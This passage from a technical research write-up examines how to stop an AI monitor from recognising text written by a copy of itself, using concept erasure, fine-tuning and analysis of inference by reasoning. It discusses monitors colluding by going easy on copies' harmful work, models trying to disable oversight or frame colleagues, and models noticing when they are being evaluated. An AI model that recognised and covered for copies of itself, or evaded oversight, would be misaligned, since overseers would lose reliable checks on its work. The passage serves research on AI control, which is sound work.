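Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, measure success by a penalty for wrong predictions instead of by accuracy. They allow any convex penalty, which includes those that researchers normally use to train classifiers. For these penalties, they proved that activations linearly guard authorship exactly when the two groups of texts have the same average activations:

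mean of x over the model's own texts = mean of x over other texts

If the two groups of texts have the same mean activation, a linear predictor's average score is the same for both. Under a convex penalty, varying the scores around that average can't reduce the expected penalty, so the predictor does no better than one that gives every text the average score. If the means differ, some linear predictor can use the difference to do better.

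The guarantee doesn't cover thresholds and rankings, which are what a monitor's developer usually cares about. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank pairs correctly when the means are equal. Suppose a score is always 0 for the model's own texts, while for other texts it is −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 the rest of the time. Both averages are 0, but a model that picked the higher-scoring text in a paired test would be right 67% of the time, and one that claimed as its own every text scoring above −0.5 would be right about 83% of the time on an equal mix. These activations satisfy the definition based on penalties but not the one based on accuracy.

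### Methods of linear erasure

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method in *Null It Out*, starts by training a linear classifier to predict the property. The classifier reads only the component of the activations along its weight vector θ, so projecting out θ makes it useless. Other directions may still carry the property, so INLP trains a new classifier on what remains and repeats the process, updating the overall projection P each time:

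P ← P(I − θθᵀ / θᵀθ)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to try to remove gender information from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network trained on the resulting embeddings still reached 85.0%.

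INLP also removes more than it needs to. When Belrose and colleagues used it to erase parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the language model BERT, 20 rounds removed 360 of 768 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still do better than guessing. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) explains part of the reason. A good predictor uses some features only to cancel noise in others, so its weight vector generally differs from the direction that links the activations to the property. The paper proves that for linear regression, removing the linking direction is enough, while INLP begins by removing the predictor's weight vector.

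Their own method, R-LACE, treats erasure as a game. A predictor chooses θ to make its total penalty small, and an eraser chooses a projection P, limited to k directions, to make it large:

min over θ, max over P:  Σ ℓ(yₙ, g⁻¹(θᵀPxₙ))

Here yₙ is the label of text n, xₙ is its activations, g⁻¹ turns a score into a prediction, and ℓ is the penalty. The search is difficult because a blend of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE (the R stands for "relaxed") therefore allows blends during the search, and it alternates small updates to the predictor and the eraser.

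Erasing a property with two values is simpler. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection based on the two group means removes gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbs the rest of the embedding less. The theorem about equal means explains why one projection is enough, since a linear predictor cannot detect gender once the means match.

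Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) also makes the means equal, but with the smallest possible change:

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean. W "whitens" the activations, rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance and no two features are correlated. Q keeps only the part correlated with the property, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. LEACE subtracts the result from x. With just two groups of texts, the formula reduces to

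r(x) = x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the two means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together.

Suppose a model's own texts are more formal than other texts on average but equally technical. Formality and technicality both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If a text scores 1 above average on both, projecting out the difference in means sets its formality to the average, which gives formality and technicality scores of (0, 1). LEACE sets its formality to the value predicted from its technicality, which gives (0.8, 1). Both methods remove the average difference between authors, but LEACE keeps the variation in formality that goes with technicality. The mean squared change across texts is 0.36 for LEACE and 1 for the ordinary projection.

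LEACE can do this because linear guardedness only requires a particular difference between texts to vanish. That leaves open where the activations end up, and LEACE keeps them as close as possible to the originals. Belrose and colleagues proved that the same formula is best for every squared distance that comes from an inner product, so the result doesn't depend on how one weights the features.

In a test on short biographies, LEACE reduced linear prediction of gender to chance, while accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. To erase part-of-speech information, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, compared with 360 for INLP. It would remove one dimension to erase the distinction between a monitor's own text and other text.

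### Authorship as a product of two features

Suppose the activations contain two features, each +1 or −1. One records whether the request was formal or casual, and the other records whether the reply was. The monitor's copy always matches the tone of the request, and another model never does. All four combinations are equally common:

| Request | Reply | Product | Author |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | The monitor's copy |
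| −1 | −1 | +1 | The monitor's copy |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | Another model |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | Another model |

The average activations are (0, 0) for both authors. The difference δ is therefore zero, and LEACE changes nothing. INLP gets no further, since a linear classifier trained with a convex penalty does no better than a constant. A threshold on the sum of the features could get three of the four combinations right, but a nonlinear reader gets all four, because |request + reply| is 2 for the copy and 0 for the other model. A neural network can compute this with two simple units:

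max(0, request + reply) + max(0, −request − reply)

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of similar units.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, use essentially the same arrangement to show that a property erased linearly at a model's last layer can still leak into the output. Some researchers had assumed it couldn't because the output layer is linear, but that layer also compares many possible answers. A linear classifier with four possible answers can identify which of the four combinations it is receiving, and the combination reveals the author. They also proved that a yes-or-no answer can't leak the property in this way if thresholded linear predictors can't predict it to begin with. Equal means don't guarantee that condition, as the threshold on the sum shows.

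The example is artificial, but a model that recognises its text by comparing it with what it would have written also checks whether two things match. G. and Lindsey's swapping experiment suggests that models make this comparison. If one layer stores the intended text and the actual text as separate features, there may be no difference in the averages for a linear eraser to remove at that layer.

### Nonlinear erasure

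One fix for the product example is to add request × reply as a third feature and erase linearly in the larger space. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) generalises this by playing the R-LACE game in a space of nonlinear features defined by a kernel, a function that measures how similar two activations are. Belrose and colleagues note that an eraser fitted with one kernel does not work well against others. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that such an eraser stops only predictors that are linear in its own feature space, so a predictor that is nonlinear in that space can still succeed.

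Another approach, from *Shielded Representations* (2023), is to train a small neural network to read the property, move each activation towards the point where the network is undecided, and repeat with a new network. This works against the networks trained along the way, but a different one may find information they missed.

Obliviator, a method by Akbari and colleagues, instead minimises a measure of statistical dependence between the activations and the property. With suitable kernels, this measure is zero only when the two are independent. In tests on gender and race in several datasets, nonlinear classifiers scored close to chance after Obliviator, compared with 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier methods.

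Erasing a property can also remove much of the other information in an activation, although newer methods remove less. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains one network to compress an activation into an erased version and another to reconstruct the original from that version plus the property's label. If the reconstruction is good, the erased version must have kept everything except the property. On BERT's activations, with gender prediction near chance at about 56%, profession accuracy remained about 74%. With Obliviator it was 56%, or 61% when Obliviator could use the profession labels during erasure.

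Simai and colleagues prove that erasure is complete if the reconstruction is perfect and the erased version is fully independent of the property. They don't claim that training meets these conditions, so the practical evidence for erasure is still that the classifiers they tried failed to recover the property. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls the general problem largely open. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that erasing a property so that no nonlinear classifier can recover it, without damaging other information, is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the activations could hide the property the way encryption hides a message.

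Researchers have also mostly tested these methods on stored activations with a separate classifier on top, but a monitor has to keep computing after the erasure. *MANCE* (2026) notes that Obliviator can return activations with a different number of dimensions, which the model's next layer couldn't accept. *MANCE* restricts its edits to the region that natural activations occupy, which should make them less disruptive.

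Simai and colleagues used their erasure method in a running model, Qwen2.5 7B, to reduce toxic language. Repeatedly replacing whole activations can cause reconstruction errors to accumulate, so they kept the original activations and added the difference between a "non-toxic" and a "toxic" reconstruction. This is a sophisticated form of steering, and their proof of complete erasure doesn't cover it.

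### Why authorship is hard to erase

A monitor has no separate evidence of authorship. It infers the author from style, content and quality, and it has to read at least two of these to judge the work. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper bound on what can survive. If the erased activations Z contain no information about the property A, then

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The left side is how much Z reveals about the original activations X, and the right side is the uncertainty about X that remains given A.

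An eraser can reach the bound and still remove information the monitor needs, because the bound limits only how many bits survive, regardless of what they mean. Suppose there are eight possible activations for the model's own texts and eight different ones for other texts, all equally likely. X then carries 4 bits of information and authorship carries 1, so 3 bits can survive. An eraser can preserve all 3 by pairing each of the model's own activations with one of the others and giving both the same output. But if it pairs the copy's secure code with another model's insecure code, the monitor can no longer tell them apart.

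Sometimes no pairing avoids this. Suppose 80% of the copy's code works, 40% of another model's does, and the monitor sees equal amounts of each. If the monitor's activations contain no information about authorship, it must approve the same share s of both. It is then wrong about at least |0.8 − s| of the copy's code and |0.4 − s| of the other model's. These add up to at least 0.4, so the average error is at least 20%, even if the original activations perfectly revealed which code worked.

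A developer only needs the monitor to treat equally good work equally, not to be completely ignorant of authorship. Erasing authorship separately among working code and among broken code would be enough. A perfectly accurate monitor satisfies this condition, so the condition imposes no minimum error. *Null It Out* uses an early version of this idea, in which each round's gender classifier is trained on examples from a single profession. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced it because gender can be unpredictable from activations across a whole dataset but still predictable among, say, nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also distinguishes overall erasure from erasure within each group relevant to the task, and describes a linear method, SPLINCE, that preserves the relationship between the activations and the task label.

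Akbari and colleagues found that erasing gender reduced profession accuracy less in Llama and DeepSeek models than in BERT, and they suggest that more capable models represent different properties more separately. When profession labels were available, DeepSeek's accuracy fell only slightly. Stronger monitors might also separate authorship from quality more cleanly. Authorship may be harder to separate, though, because it shows only in the work being judged, whereas gender and profession are distinct facts about a person.

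Redundancy is a smaller obstacle to erasure than to steering, at least within one layer, because LEACE would equalise the means of every feature between the two classes of text at once, however many features carry the authorship signal. *LLM Self-Recognition* describes a linear classifier that reads Llama 3.1 8B's activations, averaged over a one- or two-sentence news summary. Given one summary by the model and one by a person, it ranked them correctly 99% of the time, even without the prompt. It is unknown whether LEACE would also remove what separates the model's summaries from another AI model's, because people wrote all the other summaries.

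The harder problem is that later layers can rebuild what an earlier erasure removed. They couldn't do this if the eraser removed *all* information about authorship from every token's activations at one layer, but a linear eraser leaves information that a linear predictor can't read. In the product example, the next layer can multiply the two features and write the product back as a new feature that a linear predictor can read.

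Belrose and colleagues address part of this problem with "concept scrubbing". They fit LEACE at the first layer, run the next layer on the erased activations, fit LEACE again there, and continue to the last layer. Fitting every layer on the unmodified model could fail, because each erasure changes what the later layers compute. Scrubbing parts of speech raised LLaMA 7B's average prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas erasing random directions had no effect. So linear scrubbing can remove information that a model uses as it runs. It would also erase a rebuilt authorship feature before the next layer, but each layer could still recompute the feature from the information it depends on and use it immediately.

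An experiment on BERT by Belrose and colleagues may show a model rebuilding erased information. They erased part-of-speech information at one layer at a time. This barely hurt the model's word predictions until layer 8 of 12, and hurt them most at layer 11. They conclude that BERT relies on parts of speech mainly at layer 11, but it may instead be that after an early erasure, there were enough layers left to recover the information.

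### An experiment on a monitor

To test erasure, a researcher could use an open model as the monitor and collect solutions to the same programming tasks from a copy of it and from several other AI models. The researcher would run the code to see which solutions work, then select a set in which each author's solutions have the same share of broken code and similar length and perplexity.

The next step would be to erase authorship information from every layer, fitting LEACE on some tasks and authors and testing on the rest. Erasing one random direction per layer would serve as a control. With and without each intervention, the monitor would choose which of two solutions it had written and rate individual solutions for problems. These tests would measure how accurately it identifies authorship, how much more leniently it rates the copy's broken code than other models' broken code, and how well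 it distinguishes working code from broken code.

| Authorship accuracy | Extra leniency towards the copy | Separation of good and bad code | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to chance | Disappears | Unchanged | Recognition caused the leniency, and erasure removed it |
| Falls to chance | Unchanged | Unchanged | The leniency has another cause, or the monitor still uses authorship without reporting it |
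| Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | The monitor relies on nonlinear cues, or rebuilds what the eraser removes |
| Falls to chance | Disappears | Gets worse | The eraser removed information about quality along with authorship |

In the second and third cases, the researcher could train a new nonlinear probe on the scrubbed activations to check whether any authorship information remains. If it does, they could try a nonlinear eraser at a single layer, provided the eraser's output fits the next layer.

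The scrubbing would take little compute. LEACE requires no gradient-based training, and with two groups of texts it removes one direction per layer. Most of the work would go into building the balanced dataset, because the eraser would also remove any difference in quality between the authors.

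## Fine-tuning a model to stop recognising its text

Fine-tuning changes a monitor's weights once, after which it runs like any other model, whereas steering and erasure have to alter its activations every time it reads something. The developer's choice of which answers to train towards largely determines which abilities the monitor can keep. Training lowers a number called the loss, usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the desired answer. If a model can lower the loss while keeping its ability to recognise its own text, nothing in the training pushes it to lose that ability.

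### What each training target rewards

The simplest approach is to train the monitor to answer "no" whenever it is asked whether it wrote a text, using both its own texts and texts by others. If q is the probability that it answers "yes", the loss is −ln(1 − q). This loss falls whenever the monitor becomes less likely to claim a text, whoever wrote it, so training can lower it just by raising the monitor's threshold for claiming texts.

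Another option is to train the monitor to answer at random. The developer asks the same question but picks the "right" answer by tossing a coin, so the average loss for a text is

−½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q)

This is lowest when q = 0.5. A monitor that answers differently for its own texts can't reach the minimum, however reluctant it becomes. Suppose the monitor starts with a q of 0.85 for its own texts and 0.16 for others', and sees equal numbers of each:

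| Monitor | q, own texts | q, others' texts | Denial loss | Random-label loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.85 | 0.16 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| More reluctant, equally sensitive | 0.037 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 2.50 |
| Same answer for every text | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the second row, the log odds of "yes" have fallen by 5 for every text. This removes 98% of the denial loss, but the monitor still gives "yes" about 29 times as much probability for its own texts as for others. GPT-4 behaved rather like this without special training. In the individual test in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, it strongly tended not to claim any summary as its own, yet it was the only one of the three models that could tell the authors apart to any useful degree.

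Training on random labels forces the monitor to give answers that don't depend on who wrote the text. But the loss applies only to the answer, so the monitor could still work out who wrote each text and stop using the result only when asked this question in this format.

Training the monitor to decline puts even less pressure on its ability to recognise its own text. The desired answer is a fixed refusal, so the monitor only has to recognise the question and can ignore the text. One advantage of declining is that the training contains no false statements, which matters for a model whose job is to report honestly. Denial teaches the monitor to give a false answer about every text it wrote, and random labels teach it to give false answers half the time.

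The last target leaves authorship questions alone and trains the verdicts. The developer collects pairs of equally harmful work, one by a copy of the monitor and one by another model, and penalises any difference between the suspicion scores s₁ and s₂:

loss = (s₁ − s₂)² + penalty for wrong verdicts

The second term is necessary because the monitor could otherwise give everything the same score. This target is the only one of the four that acts directly on leniency, but a monitor could meet it and still recognise its own work, by estimating how lenient it would otherwise be and correcting for that. A colluding monitor could also score the training pairs fairly and still let a copy's real work through, if it could tell real work from training pairs.

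It is hard to find pairs of equally harmful work in which one piece is the monitor's own and the other is another model's. A developer could instead use authorship labels like those in the experiment by Chae and colleagues, showing the monitor the same piece of work labelled once as its own and once as another model's, and training it to give both the same score. The pairs would match perfectly, but the monitor would only learn to ignore what it is *told* about authorship and might still respond to style. The closest existing experiment to verdict training is the DPO fine-tuning by Barzdukas and colleagues, which reversed about half of a judge's harmful self-preference with little other damage. They trained the judge on another panel's choices, not on matched pairs.

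### Moving recognition to another model's text

St. Amand and colleagues instead trained models to claim another model's text as their own. They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B to claim text by Qwen 3.0 30B, and the Qwen model to claim text by GPT-OSS 120B. Each trained model then ranked several models' answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard benchmark.

After the version of the training closest to the judging task, GPT-OSS 20B ranked Qwen's answers an average of 1.14 places higher, and Qwen ranked GPT-OSS 120B's 0.33 places higher. The model still has to tell the texts apart to do this, so the training changes which text it calls its own without removing any ability. A developer who trained a monitor this way might only make it lenient towards someone else's model.

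The researchers also trained models to recognise their own text, using only about 80 examples per run. Recognition generally improved in formats and subjects the training had not covered. After this training, the two models above ranked their own answers 0.76 and 0.45 places higher. But a third, Llama 3.1 8B, ranked its own answers lower in five of seven training conditions, which may be noise or because a small model has difficulty ranking answers.

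Strengthening or redirecting self-recognition can change a judge's verdicts, but weakening it may not change them in the opposite direction. The judge's original leniency may have another cause, such as predictable wording or shared errors.

### What random labels did to GPT-3.5 and Llama 2

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's controls included versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 trained to answer at random, and the detailed results give an early indication of how training on random labels affects a model.

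After this fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 chose the summary in the same position in every pair, both when asked which summary it had written and when asked which it preferred. A monitor that did this would no longer identify its own text, but its verdicts would be worthless when comparing pairs.

GPT-3.5's recognition score also fell in the individual test, where it answered "Yes" or "No". The score compares the probability of "Yes" for the model's own summary with the probability for a human one, and 0.5 means no difference. For XSUM articles, it dropped from 0.58 to 0.50. This may be another change in response bias rather than a loss of self-recognition, because training GPT-3.5 to answer "1" every time had the same effect, although that training contained no information about authorship. The score would also be 0.5 if the model had become almost certain of "Yes" for every summary.

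Llama 2's paired recognition scores, which use the underlying probabilities, instead rose after random training, from about 0.51 to between 0.54 and 0.67. The model still chose by position in roughly three-quarters of the pairs or more. Its scores moved erratically after most kinds of training, so the increase may not mean much, but it is certainly not evidence that random training removed self-recognition.

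### Identity confusion and emergent misalignment

The most worrying result on random labels comes from research on emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on narrow bad data. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start endorsing harmful ideologies in unrelated conversations. In *Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's ability to recognise its own text affects how severe this misbehaviour is.

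The researchers used GPT-4.1, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B and ByteDance's Seed-OSS 36B. The harmful training data consisted of unpopular aesthetic preferences, risky financial advice or bad medical advice. For recognition training, they built 2,000 pairs of summaries of XSUM articles, each with one summary by the model and one by Anthropic's Claude 2.1, and trained the model to pick its own. Identity-confusion fine-tuning used the same kind of pairs and the same question, but the summary labelled as the model's own was chosen at random. They applied each kind of training before or after the harmful training, and repeated the runs with five random seeds.

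They measured misalignment in four ways and also averaged the results:

- how often the model chose the false answer in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, here with two options each
- how often it gave coherent but misaligned answers to eight open questions, as graded by GPT-4o
- whether it tried to disable oversight in a written scenario
- whether it tried to frame a colleague to gain more control over a company's resources.

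Recognition training reduced misalignment. When GPT-4.1 received it after the harmful training on aesthetic preferences, the model's average score fell from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original model's 0.03. But training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general-knowledge questions lowered the score to the same range, and on Qwen recognition training was the least effective of the four. It compared better when given before the harmful training, and on GPT-4.1 it was then the only one that lowered all four measures. On the other two models it never made misalignment substantially worse, although correct medical advice worked better in one case.

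Identity confusion, by contrast, made misalignment worse on Qwen and Seed, whether it came before or after the harmful training. GPT-4.1 has no scores because OpenAI's safety checks rejected every version that had received both kinds of training.

Tagade and colleagues interpret emergent misalignment as a loss of stability in the character that post-training gave the model. Harmful training alone reduced self-recognition to near chance in all three models and also disrupted their answers to "Who are you?" GPT-4.1 had always named itself correctly, but after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences it did so only 2% of the time, and its answers fell into about 73 groups instead of one. On this view, confusing a model about its own text further weakens the same character.

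This would be a serious problem for anyone who wants to suppress recognition in a monitor, because one of the four measures is willingness to disable oversight, and a monitor is part of that oversight.

### Did losing recognition cause the harm?

The paper compares harmful training alone with harmful training combined with confusion training, but gives no scores for models that received only confusion training. Tagade and colleagues have said that in some early results, confusion training alone made GPT-4.1 slightly misaligned, though less than harmful training alone did. Confusion training may therefore do some harm to a monitor that has had no harmful training, but early results for one model are weak evidence of how much. It may mainly amplify the damage from bad data. A developer wouldn't deliberately train a monitor on bad medical advice, but flawed training data could have a similar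 effect.

They also say confusion training reduces self-recognition to chance, but give no recognition scores for the models trained this way. A model trained on 2,000 randomly labelled examples could learn to answer "1" or "2" at random when asked about news summaries, and still recognise its own text in every other setting.

Harmful training had already reduced paired recognition to near chance, so the confusion training that followed could barely reduce it further. Misalignment increased anyway, so the extra harm probably did not come from a further loss of paired recognition. It could reflect deeper damage to the model's character, as the researchers believe, or it could have nothing to do with the self.

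The model may simply have learned to answer two-option questions carelessly. The version of TruthfulQA in this study has two options, so random guessing gives an error rate of 0.5. If carelessness raised a model's error rate from 0.3 to 0.5, its average over the four measures would rise by 0.05 without any change in its values. GPT-3.5's habit of choosing by position shows that the effects of random training can spread from one question to another. Separate scores for each measure would settle this, because careless guessing shouldn't make a model more willing to frame a colleague.

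A broader alternative is that contradictory labels do general damage. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data look innocent:

- A policy brief from Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, describes work in which ten examples were enough to compromise the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The underlying paper's title adds that fine-tuning can do this "even when users do not intend to".
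- *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which examined 150 fine-tuned checkpoints of two base models, raises the further worry that safety scores may not be repeatable across small changes such as the random seed.
- Some of the fine-tuned models in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* produced summaries that contained nothing except the characters "1" and "2".

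Tagade and colleagues' results also partly support this alternative. Training Qwen on correct financial or medical advice *before* training it on risky financial advice made misalignment worse, so confusion about identity isn't the only kind of earlier training that can have this effect. They also found that training Qwen to count words reduced misalignment only if the harmful training had damaged its ability to count words. If repairing an unrelated ability can reduce misalignment, damaging one might increase it.

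A good counterargument is that ordinary fine-tuning after the harmful training usually reduced misalignment and at worst left it unchanged, while confusion training with the same number of examples increased it. Something specific to confusion training must therefore cause the increase. Because every ordinary dataset in the comparison had correct labels, the cause could be either the random labels or the subject of the question.

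In another experiment, the researchers removed Qwen's default instruction, which tells the model that it is Qwen, during the harmful training. Misalignment fell for all three datasets, and by more than half for risky financial advice. The researchers conclude that harmful training needs a coherent character to act on. But Qwen adds this instruction automatically. If it was present during testing, the prompts differed from those in training, and misalignment may have fallen only because the bad behaviour carried over less well.

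A model can also lose the ability to recognise its own text and still know its name. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen named itself correctly 95% of the time, but its paired recognition was near chance. If a single "character" supports both abilities, it would have to be more complicated than the word suggests.

A control with random labels on a question unrelated to the self would separate the two explanations. A researcher could take 2,000 pairs of summaries by two *other* models, ask which summary is longer, and assign the answers by coin toss. If this increased misalignment as much as identity confusion does, contradictory labels would be the likely cause. The researchers' reading would be much more convincing if only the authorship version had this effect. The researcher should also run both versions without any harmful training, because a monitor's developer needs that comparison.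 A third group, trained on correct answers to the length question, would show how much damage fine-tuning in this format does by itself.

### How much the rejected GPT-4.1 models show

Tagade and colleagues treat OpenAI's rejection of the GPT-4.1 versions as qualitative evidence that confusion training made them severely misaligned. The rejection is some evidence of this, because GPT-4.1 with only the harmful training on aesthetic preferences was available for testing, so adding confusion training seems to have pushed the models past a limit.

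It is less clear what that limit measures. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the company tests fine-tuned models in 13 categories, including hate, violence, sexual material and advice on illegal acts. It blocks a model if too many responses in any one category fail. None of the categories covers sabotage of oversight, and a model could fail in one of them without being broadly misaligned. OpenAI tells the customer which categories the model failed, but Tagade and colleagues don't report them.

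The checks can also go wrong. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into plans for analysing them. The model failed the checks, and so did a rerun of an earlier job that had passed with the same data and settings. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. One faulty episode doesn't invalidate the GPT-4.1 result, but a rejection without categories or scores is weak evidence of severity. Repeating the experiment will be difficult, because OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and no longer accepts new users.

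### Whether later training would bring recognition back

Developers usually train a model in several stages, so if they suppress self-recognition early, later post-training could restore it. *From Simulation to Enaction* showed that SFT and DPO, both ordinary post-training stages, were enough to produce some implicit recognition in OLMo-3. It is harder to predict whether a model would also start claiming its texts again, because explicit recognition seems to use a different pathway.

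St. Amand and colleagues suggest that models might learn to recognise their own text as a side effect of training on related tasks, because the ability transferred readily between formats in their experiments. They add that recognition may help a model resist attacks that insert false assistant messages into a conversation. A developer who trained a monitor against such attacks could undo the suppression without noticing.

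Later training can also reduce recognition, as training on the harmful datasets did, so a test result applies only to the version of the monitor that was tested. The safest order is to suppress recognition last and test again after every update. If deliberate retraining quickly restored recognition, that would suggest the ability had never gone, which is the idea behind relearning tests.

The training examples have to come from the current version of the agent. Once a developer has fine-tuned the monitor, it is no longer an exact copy of the agent, so the text it writes may differ from the agent's. The agent also changes over time, and a monitor trained not to recognise last year's version might still recognise this year's.

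Only Tagade and colleagues appear to have published work since 2025 that directly trains models to be worse at recognising their own text. They were studying emergent misalignment and didn't ask the confused models to monitor anything. The basic experiment has not yet been done. It would involve training a monitor with each of the four targets, then checking both its verdicts on a copy's bad work and its answers about who wrote that work.

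## Working out authorship by reasoning after suppression

A monitor that no longer recognizes its own text directly may still be able to work out who wrote it. Many current models, including the one OpenAI uses to check its coding agents, are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before they answer. Steering, erasure and fine-tuning on authorship questions target signals that a monitor picks up as it reads. But a monitor that reasons can infer authorship from other facts, or recover the same evidence through more steps.

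Bayes' rule shows how prior beliefs and evidence from the text combine:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text if a copy wrote it) / P(text if another model wrote it)

Suppose that, before reading anything, a monitor assigns an 80% probability to watching a copy of itself, which is odds of 4 to 1. If suppression works perfectly, the monitor gets no evidence about the author from the text, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. If the monitor can recover some of that evidence by reasoning about the text, the ratio moves away from 1 again.

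### Inferring the author from the deployment

A monitor may just assume that it is watching a copy of itself, and suppressing self-recognition would leave that assumption in place. The company's name in the monitor's instructions and the agent's tools and file formats may support the assumption. Steering could make the monitor answer "not mine" more often, but the monitor might still act on the assumption.

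Even a small flaw in a test's set-up can reveal who wrote a text. *Style, Not Self* tested whether models could tell which of two pieces of code a named model had written. An early version of the prompt listed the two authors in the same order as their code, and most models scored 86% to 99% from the order alone. After the researchers randomised the order, no model scored above 82%.

Models also infer why someone gave them a task. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real coding sessions. Depending on the model, they wrote that they were being evaluated in 57% to 84% of the test runs and 5% to 24% of the real sessions. These models were working as agents, but if a monitor could do the same, it would weaken the best reason for suppression, which is to stop the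 monitor from distinguishing a developer's planted examples from real work by a copy of itself.

The models' conclusions could also be wrong. The model passed 61% of the runs where it correctly guessed that the test was about obeying warnings, but only 23% of those where it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions.

A developer could try to keep the monitor ignorant by removing every mention of copies and monitoring from its training data. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, showed why this may fail. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and five places with made-up names, such as "City 50337", which stood for Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no training example named the hidden city. The fine-tuned models could identify the cities, their countries and their food much more accurately than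 the baseline, without writing out any reasoning.

The models seem to have pieced the facts together during training. GPT-3.5 essentially failed at the city task when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt and didn't allow written reasoning. Even after fine-tuning, this kind of inference was unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated facts. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, though, on every task where the researchers compared them.

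GPT-3.5 had about 5,000 training examples for each city, and a filtered training set would probably contain far fewer hints about monitoring. But those hints would be much easier to interpret than a list of distances. A model that has learned that companies reuse their best models and need capable monitors would need little further reasoning to infer that it may be monitoring a copy of itself.

Making the assumption false would be more effective. If a developer had each monitor review equal amounts of work by a copy and by another model, without saying which was which, it would start each review with even odds that a copy wrote the work. This requires a second capable model but no changes to the monitor. Training the monitor to ignore authorship labels might also make the assumption matter less.

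### Comparing the text with its own attempt

A reasoning monitor can solve the agent's task itself and compare the two solutions. Two copies of a model rarely write exactly the same thing, because they pick tokens at random, but they tend to make the same choices. If a model chooses option *i* with probability pᵢ and another model chooses it with probability qᵢ, then

P(two copies agree) = Σ pᵢ²  and  P(the two models agree) = Σ pᵢqᵢ

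Suppose a program can handle errors in three ways. The monitor and its copy choose them with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the other model with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Two copies agree 66% of the time, but the monitor and the other model agree only 24% of the time. A match between the monitor's choice and the program's therefore multiplies the odds that a copy wrote the program by 2.75, and a mismatch multiplies them by about 0.45. If seven of ten such independent choices match, even odds become about 106 to 1. Real choices are not independent, and different AI assistants make many of the same ones, so the evidence would usually be much weaker.

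Projecting out an authorship direction would not stop the monitor from working out authorship by reasoning, because it needs only to solve the task itself and notice that its solution matches the one it is reviewing. Linear erasure can also fail to remove information about a match, as in the example of formal and casual replies. Training on random labels could stop the monitor from reporting its conclusion without stopping it from comparing the solutions.

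A developer could limit the monitor's reasoning so that it couldn't work out its own solution. That would probably make it a worse monitor, because solving a task is a good way to find errors in someone else's attempt. The developer could also rewrite the agent's text before the monitor reads it. This can hide the wording, but the rewrite has to preserve the choices that affect what the program does.

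### Noticing a shared solution or mistake

A monitor might also recognise an unusual solution or a mistake as one it tends to produce. It wouldn't have to write its own version, but it would need self-prediction to identify its own habits.

If the monitor shares a blind spot with the agent, it won't notice the resulting mistake, so it can't use the mistake as a clue to authorship. The clue is available only when the monitor makes a mistake while writing but catches it while reviewing. Khullar and colleagues found that GPT-5 could usually identify its own broken patches in a new conversation, so such mistakes do exist.

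No intervention seems able to stop a monitor from inferring authorship from mistakes without also damaging the monitor, because it has to read a mistake to report it. Erasing authorship information separately for working and broken code would remove average differences between authors, but the monitor would still see a particular strange bug. Such evidence may also identify a family of models more reliably than an exact copy. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that models from one family can have similar blind spots, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

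### Changing the text instead of the monitor

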